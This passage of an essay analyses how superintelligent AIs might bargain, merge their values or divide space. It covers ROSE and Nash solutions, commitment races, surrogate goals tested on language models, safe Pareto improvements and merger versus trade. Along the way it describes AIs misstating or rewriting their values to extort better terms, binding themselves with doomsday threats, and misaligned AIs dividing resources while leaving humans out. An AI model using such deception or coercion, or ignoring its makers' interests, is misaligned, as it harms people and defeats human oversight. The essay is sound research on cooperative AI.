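One candidate was the cooperation-competition value, or CoCo value, which Adam and Ehud Kalai devised for parties that can pay each other. Diffractor explains it with two hot dog sellers, who can each go to a beach or an airport:

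| | Alice at the beach | Alice at the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the beach | Bob earns 50, Alice 100 | Bob earns 100, Alice 100 |
| Bob at the airport | Bob earns 50, Alice 200 | Bob earns 25, Alice 50 |

Together they earn the most, 250, if Alice goes to the beach and Bob goes to the airport. If each only wanted to earn more than the other, both would go to the beach, and Alice would earn 50 more than Bob. Under the CoCo value, they earn the 250 and divide it so that Alice still gets 50 more. She gets 150 and Bob gets 100, so she pays him 50.

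Diffractor found that the CoCo value and Nash's solution are special cases of a more general solution that Harsanyi published in 1963. Both have the weakness of rewarding a party for being able to hurt the other. If Alice acquired a button that destroyed 40 of Bob's income at no cost to her, her lead would grow to 90. She would get 170 and Bob 80, even if she never pressed it.

Diffractor's alternative is the ROSE value, short for random-order surplus extraction. A coin toss decides who commits to a location first. If Alice does, she chooses the beach. Bob can earn 50 wherever he goes, so she can get him to choose the airport by leaving him barely more than 50, and claim the other 200. If Bob commits first, he chooses the beach. Alice can then earn 100 wherever she goes, so he can get her to choose the airport and claim the other 100. But Alice can offer him the same 100 to move to the airport,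 which raises their total to 250, and keep 150. The ROSE value is the average of the two cases, 175 for Alice and 75 for Bob. Alice's button would not change it. Pressing the button would let her leave Bob 40 less, but there would also be 40 less for her to claim.

In a simple bargain, each side starts from the most it could get while leaving the other just willing to agree, which is 68 units for A and 52 for B. Each then gives up 10, so A gets 58 and B gets 42. With square-root utilities, the split is about 59 to 41, the same as Nash's solution to the nearest unit.

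The two rules differ more when failure would be terrible for one side. Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units and their utilities are linear. Having no deal would be worth 0 to A but as bad for B as ending up with −50 units. Nash's solution would give A 75 units and B 25. The ROSE value would give each side 50, because A can't claim more than all 100 units however desperate B is.

This makes the ROSE value a promising but unfinished rule. Diffractor proved that it is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions when one party can act and the other can only pay, but was not satisfied with the conditions needed for two parties in general. Threats that punish only some of the other side's choices can still benefit the side that makes them. A single bargain can also have several ROSE points. Diffractor suggested bargaining again over which one to choose, and expected repeated rounds to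 leave very little to argue about, but did not prove it.

Little work seems to have followed. *Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions* (ProgramCrafter, 2024), to which nobody posted an answer, suggested two changes. The first was to average over sequences in which a party can move more than once. The second was to assume that some value is lost whenever one party transfers it to another.

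### What counts as strength

A reader of Diffractor's work asked where the ratios in a value handshake should come from, and found the odds of victory an unsatisfying answer because a small difference in power can mean a large difference in the odds. In the model by Garfinkel and Syropoulos, a country's chance of winning equals its share of all the weapons, so a country with 10 percent more weapons than its opponent has about a 52 percent chance. If the odds depended on the tenth power of the number of weapons, that country's chance would be about 72 percent. If the odds set the shares, A and B could therefore be almost equally powerful and still have to accept very unequal shares.

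If defense is easier than attack, the weights depend more on the territory each side holds and less on its odds of winning a war to the finish. Suppose A holds 70 units and B holds 30, neither can conquer the other, and each uses 5 units to guard the border. Without a deal they keep 65 and 25. With one, Nash's solution gives them 70 and 30, which matches the territory they hold.

Better technology can also make resources more valuable. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* proposes splitting the money equally when Bob can exchange tokens for far more money than Alice can. One reader objected that this places no value on Bob's ability. The author answered that the deal needs Alice's agreement as much as Bob's, and that Bob should first recover whatever he had spent to acquire the ability. By that rule, a civilization that had spent a billion years developing its technology might claim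 a very large amount before the split.

In the standard model of haggling, the parties take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a small risk that the talks collapse. If that risk is 10 percent, the side that makes the first offer gets about 10.5 of the 20 units that peace saves. At 1 percent it gets 10.05, and as the risk approaches zero the division approaches Nash's solution. If the parties instead lose value through delay, the more patient one gets a larger share. If the gain from a deal lost its value to B twice as fast as to A, A would get about two thirds of the 20 units, for a division of 61 to 39. An AI that doesn't care when its paperclips exist could be extremely patient, and would worry only about resources that became unreachable during the talks.

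Attitudes to risk can matter more than the choice between Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. If A's utility is linear and B's is the square root of its units, Nash's solution gives B only about 30.5 units, compared with 42 when both are linear. B's fleet and territory are the same in both cases, but it gets less because a collapse of the talks would be worse for it, so it will give up more to avoid one. If their attitudes were reversed, A's share would fall to about 47. An odds-based rule doesn't depend on attitudes to risk, which may be a reason for a cautious civilization to prefer it.

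### Parties with no power to fight

Suppose A meets C, a civilization that can't win a war or damage anything while losing one. War would give A all 100 units without destroying any. Peace would save nothing, so C would get nothing under any rule that A would accept. If C could destroy 5 units while losing, A would expect only 95 from war, and Nash's solution would give C 2.5. Even a small ability to cause damage would therefore get C a share under Nash's solution, though the odds rule would still give it nothing.

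One participant in the discussion of Diffractor's posts wanted a rule that also benefits those who can't contribute, since most humans may be in that position once advanced AI exists. Another replied that the rules describe how parties with conflicting goals reach a compromise, and that a party with nothing to offer has nothing to bargain with. On this view, if the strong care about the weak, their utility functions already include that concern, and if they don't, they have no reason to adopt a rule that favors the weak. The second participant added that if contributing nothing earned a share, anyone could demand extra shares for a pet rock or imaginary friends.

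C would therefore depend on A's goodwill. If A valued each of the first 3 units given to C twice as much as a unit of paperclips, it would give C those 3 units. In a merger with B, A could include the same concern in the successor's goal, but C's interests would count only as part of A's weight. The makers of a misaligned AI would be in C's position. In Alexander's story, humans built the paperclip AI, and his 60-40 mix of paperclips and thumbtacks includes nothing for them.

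AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo compares this with colonial history. The European powers fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of Africa, Asia and South America among themselves more or less peacefully. He imagines a member of a Native American tribe who hopes to benefit from the laws that keep the peace between European nations by registering as a nation, signing treaties and relying on the balance of power, and says this hope would have been disastrously wrong. Kokotajlo expects something similar if there are several advanced AIs. They might compete furiously, or even fight, and still manage to reach a deal that leaves humans out.

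The comparison is good evidence that rivals can cooperate against outsiders without trusting each other much. It is weaker evidence about mergers, since the European powers never merged and kept fighting each other. Their rivalry made some local peoples valuable as allies, although Kokotajlo notes that the Europeans often excluded their allies in the end.

C might have the same kind of value while A and B were still rivals. If C's help would raise A's chance of beating B from 0.60 to 0.65, A's share under Nash's solution would rise from 58 units to 62, so A could promise C up to 4 units without losing by it. Once A and B merged, C's help would be worth nothing, so C could collect what A had promised only if the successor's goal already included it.

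## Can threats, early commitments or false values spoil the bargain?

The Nash solution starts from what each side would get in a war, so either side can improve its terms by making war worse for the other. Suppose B prepares to destroy 60 of the 80 remaining units if it loses. A would then hold only 20 units after winning, so war would be worth 0.6 × 20 = 12 to A instead of 48. War is still worth 32 to B, because B destroys the units only if it has already lost. A deal now saves 56 units, and splitting those equally gives A 12 + 28 = 40 and B 32 + 28 = 60. The threat has raised B's share from 42 units to 60, even though B is no more likely to win a war.

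A can make the same threat. If A would also destroy 60 units after a defeat, war would be worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 to B, and the division would be 52 to 48. Each side gains by threatening, whatever the other does. If the talks succeed, the threats only move units from one side to the other, but if they fail, the war leaves an average of 20 units instead of 80.

### Which threats would work?

Once B has lost, blowing up factories won't produce any thumbtacks. If A offered the defeated B one unit to leave the rest alone, B would do better to accept, and if A foresaw this, it could ignore the threat. B therefore has to bind itself in advance, for example by building a device that goes off after a defeat unless A hands over a fixed ransom. Suppose the ransom is half of the 60 units at stake. A would hand it over, so war would be worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 to A and 32 + 0.6 × 30 = 50 to B. Nash's solution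 again gives A 40 and B 60, even though both sides expect the device never to go off.

A's best defense is a reputation for ignoring such devices. Suppose A offers 42 units, as it would if B had no device, and fights if B insists on more. B can then take 42 units from the deal or get 32 from war, so it has nothing to gain from building a device.

A milder policy also removes the incentive. A could give in to a demand for 60 units with a probability of 0.35 and fight otherwise. B would then expect 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 32 = 41.8 units from making the demand, slightly less than the 42 it could have had. If B made the demand anyway, there would still be a 35% chance of peace. One commenter on DiGiovanni's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), a plan for work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, expected smart agents to solve the whole problem with policies of this kind. DiGiovanni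 replied that such a policy deters only a rival that knows about it before committing. If B built its device earlier, expecting A to give in, A's policy comes too late to deter it, and A has to choose between 40 units and a war worth 12.

A policy of refusing threats also requires A to recognize them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as an announcement that one will do something harmful unless the other side complies, when one would otherwise have no interest in doing it. B's device fits this description, but so does much ordinary bargaining. When A offers 42 units, it implies that it will fight if B refuses. If A would rather live next to B in peace than fight, it would start a war only to get better terms, so the 48 and 32 units that the bargain starts from are also the result of a threat.

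Some destruction, though, is ordinary defense. A retreating army burns supplies to keep them from the enemy, and B would do the same if it improved B's chance of winning, even if no bargain were possible. To distinguish defense from extortion, A and B would have to agree on what each would have done without the possibility of a bargain. Each also gains by calling the other's demands extortion and its own reasonable.

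### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes what can happen when both sides see the advantage of binding themselves early. He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how they came to face their present options. Such an agent will threaten a rival it expects to give in, and will itself give in to credible threats unless doing so would invite too many more. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve.

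What matters in this race is what each side knew of the other's commitments when it made its own, not which side committed first in time. If B studies A and learns that A has bound itself to demand 60 units, B's best response is to settle for what is left, if that beats war. B would have done better to bind itself before studying A. Both sides would benefit from learning more about the world and each other before committing, but each individually has a reason to commit sooner, when it knows less. A civilization might therefore fix its bargaining policy long before it meets anyone, and long before it is good at thinking about bargaining.

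Suppose A and B have built devices that destroy 60 units after a defeat, so war is worth 12 to A and 8 to B. Each can insist on 60 units or settle for 40. If both settle, they share the remaining 20 units.

| | B insists on 60 | B settles for 40 |
|---|---|---|
| A insists on 60 | War: A expects 12, B expects 8 | A gets 60, B gets 40 |
| A settles for 40 | A gets 40, B gets 60 | A gets 50, B gets 50 |

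A does better by insisting if it thinks the chance that B will insist is below 10/38, or about 26 percent. For B the threshold is 10/42, or about 24 percent. If each thinks that the other will probably be reasonable, both insist, and they fight a war that leaves each with far less than the 40 units it could have had by settling. (Without the devices, A would never settle for 40, because an ordinary war is worth 48 to it. B's demand for 60 would then lead to war whatever A had committed to.)

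DiGiovanni gives a similar example, in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent before either can check what the other has done. Two civilizations in different galaxies could commit a million years apart, and the second might still not know about the first's commitment. Each could promise to drop its demand if the two demands conflicted. But a rival that knew about the promise could safely insist on 60 percent, so each side has a reason not to make the promise.

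Kokotajlo argues that even superintelligences could fall into this trap, because they may make the commitment before they are clever enough to avoid it. People rarely ruin each other this way, but they also find it very hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't make herself do it. An AI could bind itself simply by altering its code.

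Intelligence may not be enough later on either. Oesterheld told AXRP that an agent can be extremely good at responding to its surroundings and still end up in a bad equilibrium, because everyone in that equilibrium is already responding perfectly to everyone else. He also noted that humans have had a long time to discard conventions that fail, while AIs that meet for the first time have no shared conventions. These arguments show that a commitment race is possible but give little evidence of how likely one is, and Kokotajlo himself was not certain that the problem is a big one. A young civilization that understood the danger might commit only to a bargaining procedure and leave the terms of the deal open.

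### Two fair offers that don't match

A and B could end up at war even if neither wanted more than its fair share. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each decide early to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

Even a small disagreement over shares can lead to war. When an outside obstacle rules out any deal that gives B more than 45 units, Nash's solution gives B 42, while Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives A about 60. If B had committed to accept nothing below its Nash share and A nothing below its Kalai-Smorodinsky share, their demands would total about 102 units, and they would fight a war that wastes 20 units over a difference of about 2.

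*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov, Clifton and colleagues, 2021) shows that such standards can all be reasonable and still conflict. In one of its games, two players each choose one of two options, and both get nothing unless their choices match. The first option gives them 4 and 1, the second 2 and 2. Someone who wants the highest total picks the first option. Someone who wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible picks the second. Someone who follows Nash's standard picks a fair coin toss between the two, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, because that maximizes the product of their average payoffs. Players who follow different standards can fail to match and get nothing.

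When a game treats both players alike, every impartial standard leads to the same outcome. The standards can disagree when the players differ, as two civilizations with separate histories almost certainly would. They still rule out some outcomes. If one option gave the players 15 and 10 and the other gave them 1 and 11, no impartial standard would rank the second higher. But several candidates can remain. Greater openness wouldn't settle the matter, because the two sides could know each other's payoffs exactly and still disagree about what is fair, as *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also notes.

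Stastny and colleagues found that agents trained to follow more than one standard cooperated considerably more often than agents that knew only one. But if A will accept either of two standards and B will accept only the one that favors B, they will use B's. A can protect itself by becoming less flexible, which brings back the risk of a clash.

### Making a clash less destructive

Nobody has found a way to guarantee agreement, so several researchers have tried to make disagreement less harmful. One method is to give an AI a surrogate goal, which redirects threats toward something harmless. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

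Suppose A appoints an agent to negotiate and makes it care as much about B lighting a beacon as about losing 60 units. B can now threaten to light the beacon. A's negotiator concedes as much as before, so the division is still 40 to 60 and B has no reason to object. But if the talks fail and B loses the war, B lights the beacon and the factories survive. War is therefore worth 48 units again by A's original goal, rather than 12.

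This works only if B believes that the negotiator really cares about the beacon, and if lighting it takes B no more resources than blowing up the factories. B also needs a reason to switch from one threat to the other. A could provide one by making its negotiator slightly less willing to give in to the original threat, but then A might fare worse against a rival that ignored the beacon. DiGiovanni suggests that A may have to adopt the surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment. If A already knew the threat was harmless, it would be tempted to demand more, and B would have no reason to cooperate with that. An AI could also lose the option of adopting a surrogate goal if its makers, as a safety measure, had forbidden it to change its values without human approval and a war then killed all the humans.

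Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals in language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and tried to make the models give in to both equally often. Simply instructing a model to care about burned money worked badly. Fine-tuning worked much better, as did a three-step procedure in which the model checks for a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary one, and responds to the translation in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals. This procedure also disturbed the model's other behavior least. The experiments measured how the threatened side behaves but did not address the harder problem of convincing the threatener.

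A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the general idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021), using the example of two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each sends a delegate, who can demand the desert or hold back. If both delegates demand it and have armies to back them, the countries go to war and each loses 3 points. If only one demands it, that delegate's country gets 2 points and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each country gets 1.

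The countries can improve on this without predicting what their delegates will do. Both order their delegates to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as a loss of 3 points. The delegates then face a game with exactly the same structure as before, so they should make the same choices. Choices that would have led to war now lead to a harmless quarrel that leaves each country with 1 point. Both sets of orders have to be visible and binding, and each must apply only if the other side has given matching orders. Otherwise, one country could send its army against an unarmed neighbor.

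A and B could similarly agree to replace the war with a lottery for all 100 units, in which A keeps its 0.6 chance of winning. A clash would then be worth 60 to A and 40 to B. But if the negotiators acted on those numbers, A's negotiators would never settle for 40 units, and both sides would insist more often. The negotiators must therefore keep bargaining as if a clash were worth 12 to A and 8 to B. DiGiovanni lists as an open problem how a party could show that the prospect of a less destructive clash had not raised its demands.

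### Would each side agree to the remedy?

Two sides may fail to agree on a change that would benefit both if each prefers a different change, or fears that willingness to compromise will look like weakness. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that start with a default demand and can renegotiate. If the two defaults would lead to a wasteful clash, the programs search for an outcome that both sides prefer to the clash. Otherwise, the defaults stand.

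DiGiovanni's agenda illustrates this with a case very close to a value handshake. Two AIs negotiate over which values to give a successor. One demands 50 percent and the other 80, and by default their disagreement would set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, both still try to take over, but neither uses the device. The same change would restore the value of war from 12 units to 48 for A and from 8 to 32 for B.

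To avoid a new quarrel over which improvement to choose, each program can announce a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs pick an efficient point in the overlap. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each side does at least as well by its own estimate if it is willing to renegotiate in this way, and that each then gets at least as much as it would in the efficient outcome it likes least. These assumptions include that the programs can read each other exactly and that each side is certain the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

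How useful the guarantee is depends on which deals are possible. If A and B could choose only between 60-40 and 40-60, or a lottery between them, each would be sure of at least 40 units, far more than 12 or 8. But if they can divide the 100 units any way they like, A's least favorite efficient outcome is for B to take everything. A's guaranteed minimum is then 0, less than it expects from even the most destructive war. The theorem therefore helps least in the simple case that the paperclip example describes.

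*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relies instead on promises that the parties can verify only afterwards, which would suit civilizations that can't read each other's code. Someone would still have to remain to punish a breach, so such promises fit the negotiations better than the merger itself.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) have the players commit to turning each result of a purely symbolic game into real actions and payments, then play that game. The payoffs keep the same relative sizes, so the players should choose as they would have in the original game. In one version of Chicken, the commitments raise each driver's payoff in a crash from −9 to −2, and no other result gets worse for anyone.

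Payments between A and B can't achieve this in their demand game. Every peaceful result already uses all 100 units, so there is nothing to add, and if only the clash improved, both sides would insist more often. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose selling the savings to an outsider. A and B commit never to fight. If both insist on 60, A gets 12 units, B gets 8, and the outsider gets the 80 that they would have lost by fighting. An outsider who put the chance of this at 6 percent should pay about 5 units for the claim, and A and B share that payment in advance. The outsider must have no influence on their choices, and the price must stay hidden until they have chosen, because knowing it would reveal what the outsider expects. Two powers alone in their region would have nobody to sell to, though they could exchange claims with another pair in the same position.

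In tests on 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine options per player, payments made safe Pareto improvements available far more often than earlier methods had. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on an improvement, because they gave the players more to bargain over. If the players fail to agree on one, though, they only return to the original game.

### Lying about a goal, or changing it

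All these calculations use the parties' utility functions, which gives each party a reason to misstate its own. If A has linear utility and a more cautious B has square-root utility, Nash's solution gives B about 30.5 units. B would get 42 if it convinced A that B's utility was linear too. B could also pretend to want something it doesn't care about and then give it up in return for a concession.

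A merger makes some of these lies harmful to the liar, because the successor will act on the goal that the parties write into it. If B falsely claimed to be indifferent to risk, the successor might later stake nearly all of B's thumbtacks on a gamble that is only slightly favorable on average, which B would hate. B could avoid this by settling the division first and then correcting its goal, but the correction would reveal the lie while A could still walk away.

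Ngo raised a harder case in his 2025 exchange with Dai. An agent demands more cake because, it says, it gets very angry without it. This may start as a bluff, but the agent can then rewrite itself so that it really does get that angry. Joint construction wouldn't expose the trick, because both sides would watch the angry program go into the new machine, and the agent would seem to have proved that it had always been like this.

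Suppose B rewrites itself so that it would rather fight than accept less than 50 units. A still needs 48, so only 2 units are left to bargain over. If they split those equally, A gets 49 and B gets 51. Measured in thumbtacks, B has gained 9 units from the change. But if A has also rewritten itself to refuse anything below 55, the two minimums add up to 105, more than the 100 available, and they go to war. A change of values can therefore work just like a commitment to a demand, and two such changes can clash in the same way.

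A bargaining rule could divide the units as if each side had already altered its values in the way it would want to, so that neither would gain by actually altering them. But the best change for A depends on the change B makes, so applying the rule would first require solving the commitment race it was meant to prevent. The new rule might also have none of the properties that made the original attractive.

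Dai replied that the two sides should bargain over each AI's original values, inferred from its history, rather than the values it reports or even verifiably has now. This proposal is still subject to Ngo's doubt that detection can keep ahead of deception between equals.

Even perfect detection would come too late if B had already changed its values. A might be certain that the original B would have accepted 42 units, but the current B would rather fight than accept them. A could insist on 42 and get a war, or give in and reward the change. Dai's proposal works mainly as a deterrent, so B has to know before it rewrites itself that A will bargain only with the values B started with.

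## Is merging better than dividing space or trading?

Instead of merging, A and B could avoid a war by drawing a border and either leaving each other alone or trading across it. If the 100 units are all alike and each AI only wants as much of its own product as possible, a border that gives A 60 units and B 40 already puts every unit to use. Trade would add nothing, and a merger would save only the resources used to guard the border.

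Alexander's case for merging assumes that some materials suit one product better than the other. Suppose A and B are equally strong. 50 of the 100 units are a metal that yields 2 paperclips or 1 thumbtack per unit, and the other 50 are a metal that yields 1 paperclip or 2 thumbtacks. If each AI takes half of each metal and works alone, A makes 25 × 2 + 25 × 1 = 75 paperclips, and B makes 75 thumbtacks. If they instead use all of the first metal for paperclips and all of the second for thumbtacks, they get 100 of each.

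A successor that weighted both products equally would specialize in this way. But A and B could get the same result by swapping 25 units of one metal for 25 of the other. If the two metals lay in separate regions, they could draw the border between those regions and never need to trade. Since A and B could get the 25 extra paperclips without merging, the merger's advantage is that it saves whatever resources the trade would use up.

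| Arrangement | Paperclips | Thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|
| Border without trade | 75 | 75 |
| Border with trade that wastes a tenth of the gain | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Merger, before the cost of setting it up | 100 | 100 |

### What trade would cost

Dai's comparison of trade and merger follows the way economists have explained the size of firms since Ronald Coase's work in 1937. A company stops growing when one more task would cost more to manage in-house than to buy from outside. A merged AI has no staff to manage, so merging requires only a single verification at the start, while trade uses resources for as long as it continues. If trade used half a unit of resources every million years and a merger used 20 units once, the merger would have used less in total after 40 million years, and a patient AI could easily wait that long.

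Trade between superintelligences might use very few resources, though. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts that the resources used would be tiny compared with the gains. Superintelligent delegates would have plenty of time to search for good deals, and they could write contracts that nobody can break. The technology that makes a merger safe would also help, because if A and B can jointly build a successor that both trust with everything, they can presumably build a much smaller machine that enforces one contract.

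In *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*, the futures researcher Anders Sandberg thinks that civilizations are unlikely to bargain over raw materials, because moving them so far would cancel the gain. He expects them to exchange information or services instead. A and B could exchange services by sending only messages across the border, since neither cares where its product is. A would turn its 25 units of thumbtack metal into 50 thumbtacks for B, and B would turn its 25 units of paperclip metal into 50 paperclips for A.

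Each side would then hold goods that the other values, which makes the deal partly self-enforcing. If A melted down the 50 thumbtacks, it could make 25 more paperclips. But B would eventually see this and melt down the 50 paperclips it had made, leaving A with 75 again. A should take this threat seriously, because B would gain 25 thumbtacks by carrying it out.

The arrangement fails if the two sides lose contact. The expansion of space will eventually cut off galaxies that are far enough apart, and after that each side would gain by melting down whatever it had made for the other. If A cares how many paperclips exist in the end and foresees this, it has no reason to enter the arrangement. A merger avoids the problem because copies of the successor on both sides would still want both products after losing contact. This is probably a stronger argument for merging than saving the effort of haggling,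 but it doesn't apply to the Milky Way and Andromeda, which gravity holds together.

A successor might also take continuing work to maintain. In a 2023 interview, Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that he finds a single galactic supermind very unlikely, because information processing generally works better in separate compartments. He expects future minds to relate to each other in as many ways as corporations do now, including mergers, consortia, subcontracting and cartels. Separate minds could still share a merged goal, so copies of the successor could run different regions. But the copies would be out of touch for millions of years at a time, and each would have to keep its goal from drifting. If they had to keep checking one another, the single verification Dai describes would not be enough.

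### Goals that reach across the border

A civilization that wanted only a thousand well-kept worlds near home would gain little from merging. A border around those worlds would give it everything it wanted, and it could trade away the rest of its territory for little in return. Forethought describes a similar bargain between people with ordinary moral views and total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible wherever it occurs. The first group takes the Milky Way, the second takes every other galaxy within reach, and each gets a future close to the best it can imagine. This is an example of moral trade, which the Future of Humanity Institute's *Research on Moral Trade* (2015) describes as an arrangement that makes things better by every participant's ethical views. After this division, neither group would gain much by merging.

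Forethought thinks that two parties whose goals are both linear in resources would gain little from trade unless they found a hybrid good, meaning something that serves both goals at once. For example, if one party cared only about bliss and the other about wisdom, they could create a society that had both.

For A and B, a hybrid would be an object that counts as both a paperclip and a thumbtack. Suppose a hybrid takes 1.25 units of metal, an ordinary paperclip or thumbtack takes 1, and A and B have 60 and 40 units. Together they could make 80 hybrids, which would give A 80 paperclips instead of 60 and B 80 thumbtacks instead of 40. Without a deal, though, A would do better to make 60 ordinary paperclips than 48 hybrids, whatever B did, and B would likewise do better to make ordinary thumbtacks. They would need a binding treaty or a merger to get the 80 hybrids. Forethought doubts that hybrids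 this good exist when each goal is best served by something very specific.

A concern shared by A and B can lead to the same problem. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. Suppose A and B had 50 units each, and each valued a unit of forest, anywhere, at 0.6 of a unit of its own product. Acting alone, neither would plant any forest. If both planted only forest, each would value the resulting 100 units at 60, more than the 50 it would get from its own product.

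Civilizations have the most to gain from merging when their goals concern what happens everywhere, including places the other side controls. Suppose a civilization that wants only to prevent suffering borders one that builds worlds with some suffering in them. A border alone would do nothing for the victims on the other side. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that a civilization with this goal would make a very bad neighbor, because it would have a reason to take resources from others even if it had no use for them itself. It could have reason to attack even if conquest would be difficult, since it gains whenever the other side loses the means to build such worlds.

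Trade could solve much of this. If the builders could remove 90 percent of the suffering by giving up 1 percent of their output, their neighbor could give them 2 percent in return and both would be better off. But the neighbor would have to inspect every world indefinitely, because the builders don't care about the suffering and would keep more of their output by cheating. The builders could also extort the neighbor. Forethought gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over resources. The builders could likewise design crueler worlds and demand resources to stop. A successor with both goals would not threaten itself, and it would remove suffering wherever doing so took few resources.

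In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld argues for a related conclusion, that civilizations that can never communicate get the full benefit of cooperation only if they all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's utility functions. He imagines someone who wants only to reduce suffering and has nearly eliminated it locally. With the same effort, this person could either reduce suffering by one more unit or do 100 units of good by other people's standards. If everyone in a similar position chose the second option, they would all gain, because others would relieve suffering where much of it remains.

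A and B must therefore each care about what happens in the other's territory, since an agent gains nothing from changes to a place it doesn't care about. Each must also act on the shared sum, which it could do without moving or shutting down. If A and B fully carried out the best possible trade agreement, they would behave just as a merged agent would. The choice between merging and trading depends on which is easier to verify and keep in force.

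Merging early may also have an advantage. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that some deals benefit both sides only while they share the same uncertainty about the future. Suppose two equal civilizations each own a region, and they know that one region will yield 100 units and the other nothing, but not which. If each civilization's utility is the square root of the units it gets, its expected utility is 5 if it keeps only its own yield and about 7 if they agree to split the total equally. Once a survey showed which region was rich, its owner would refuse to share. An early merger would commit both of them to sharing, though an insurance contract would work as well if they could enforce it. Civilizations like A and B, whose utility is linear, gain nothing from such insurance.

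### Would a border hold without a treaty?

*Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) works out the shape of the boundary between two expanding civilizations, A and B, that neither share nor fight over resources. If both started at the same time and expand at the same speed, they meet at a flat plane halfway between their origins. If A started earlier, the boundary is a hyperboloid, a curved surface that bends around B and leaves A with more space. A and B don't have to negotiate this border, because each stops where it finds the other.

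Whether either civilization would later try to move the border depends on how attack compares with defense. In June 2026 Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Sandberg, argued that defense has the advantage, using the example of an attack from Andromeda on an equally advanced civilization in the Milky Way. Lasers would arrive without warning, but the attacker would be aiming at targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit stars and planets, whose paths are predictable, but not habitats that changed course at random. Missiles could steer toward such habitats. But a missile traveling at 90 percent of the speed of light would arrive roughly 250,000 years after the light from its launch, and the defender would only have to push it slightly off course. An invasion fleet would have to brake for thousands of years in full view of the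 defender.

Wiblin concludes that an attacker would use more resources than it could capture, so each galaxy would probably stay with whoever settled it first. Even a paperclip maximizer would make more paperclips by not attacking. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* similarly concludes that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, the initial division of them could last indefinitely, although the owners might later trade or give away some of them.

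An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, objects that laser beams would spread much more over such distances than the argument allows, and that assuming two equally capable opponents almost decides the question in advance. It still predicts that defense would win between galaxies, partly because weaker lasers hurt the attacker. The objection about equality matters more for A and B. Wiblin himself says that defense works for mature civilizations that have prepared for an attack, and that one still on planets or around stars would be an easy target.

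Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that the likelihood of war also depends on distance. Everything in orbit around the Earth is within easy reach of lasers and missiles, while people farther away have time to move. A civilization that learned to travel well between stars might make neighboring solar systems vulnerable again. He expects peace on the largest scales, because the parties are drifting apart and eventually can't signal each other.

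This weakens Alexander's story in its own setting, a meeting between two galaxies. If neither galaxy can conquer the other, A can't have a 60 percent chance of winning everything, and a war could not threaten either with extinction. Each would keep what it holds, and a merger would save only the resources spent on defense and trade. The savings on defense could be considerable if each had to keep its population scattered and moving, which wastes energy. But the merged civilization could gather its population around its stars again only if it had no other neighbors to fear.

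The inspections before a merger would also weaken the defenses that make the border safe. Distance protects B mainly because A doesn't know where B's habitats are. Sandberg describes a trade-off between information and destructive energy, in which an attacker who knows exactly where its target is and how it thinks needs very little force, so he worries more about computer viruses and persuasive ideas than about explosions. The inspections would give A this kind of knowledge, and if the merger then failed, B's border would be much weaker than before.

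Even with perfect defenses against conquest, a side that could trigger vacuum collapse could ruin territory it could never capture. Sandberg thinks the expansion of space would keep the collapse from destroying everything, but two neighboring galaxies would be too close together to escape it. In his talk, he lists scorched-earth strategies among the deterrents to war, but an AI that feared a reckless neighbor might still prefer merging with it to living beside it.

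### Allies, neighbors and further mergers

The other advantage of merging that Alexander gives is a united front. Suppose A has 60 units of strength, B has 40, and a third power, C, has 80. If each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the combined strength, A alone would beat C with a probability of 60/140, or 43 percent. A and B together would win with a probability of 100/180, or 56 percent. A loyal alliance would have the same odds as a merger, but B could stay out while A and C wore each other down, or accept a piece of A's territory from C in return for staying neutral. A merger prevents this because B would no longer be a separate party.

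This advantage is large only where attacks can succeed. If C can't conquer A, A doesn't need B's help. Two of the arguments for peace therefore work against each other, because a united front is worth less when borders are easier to hold.

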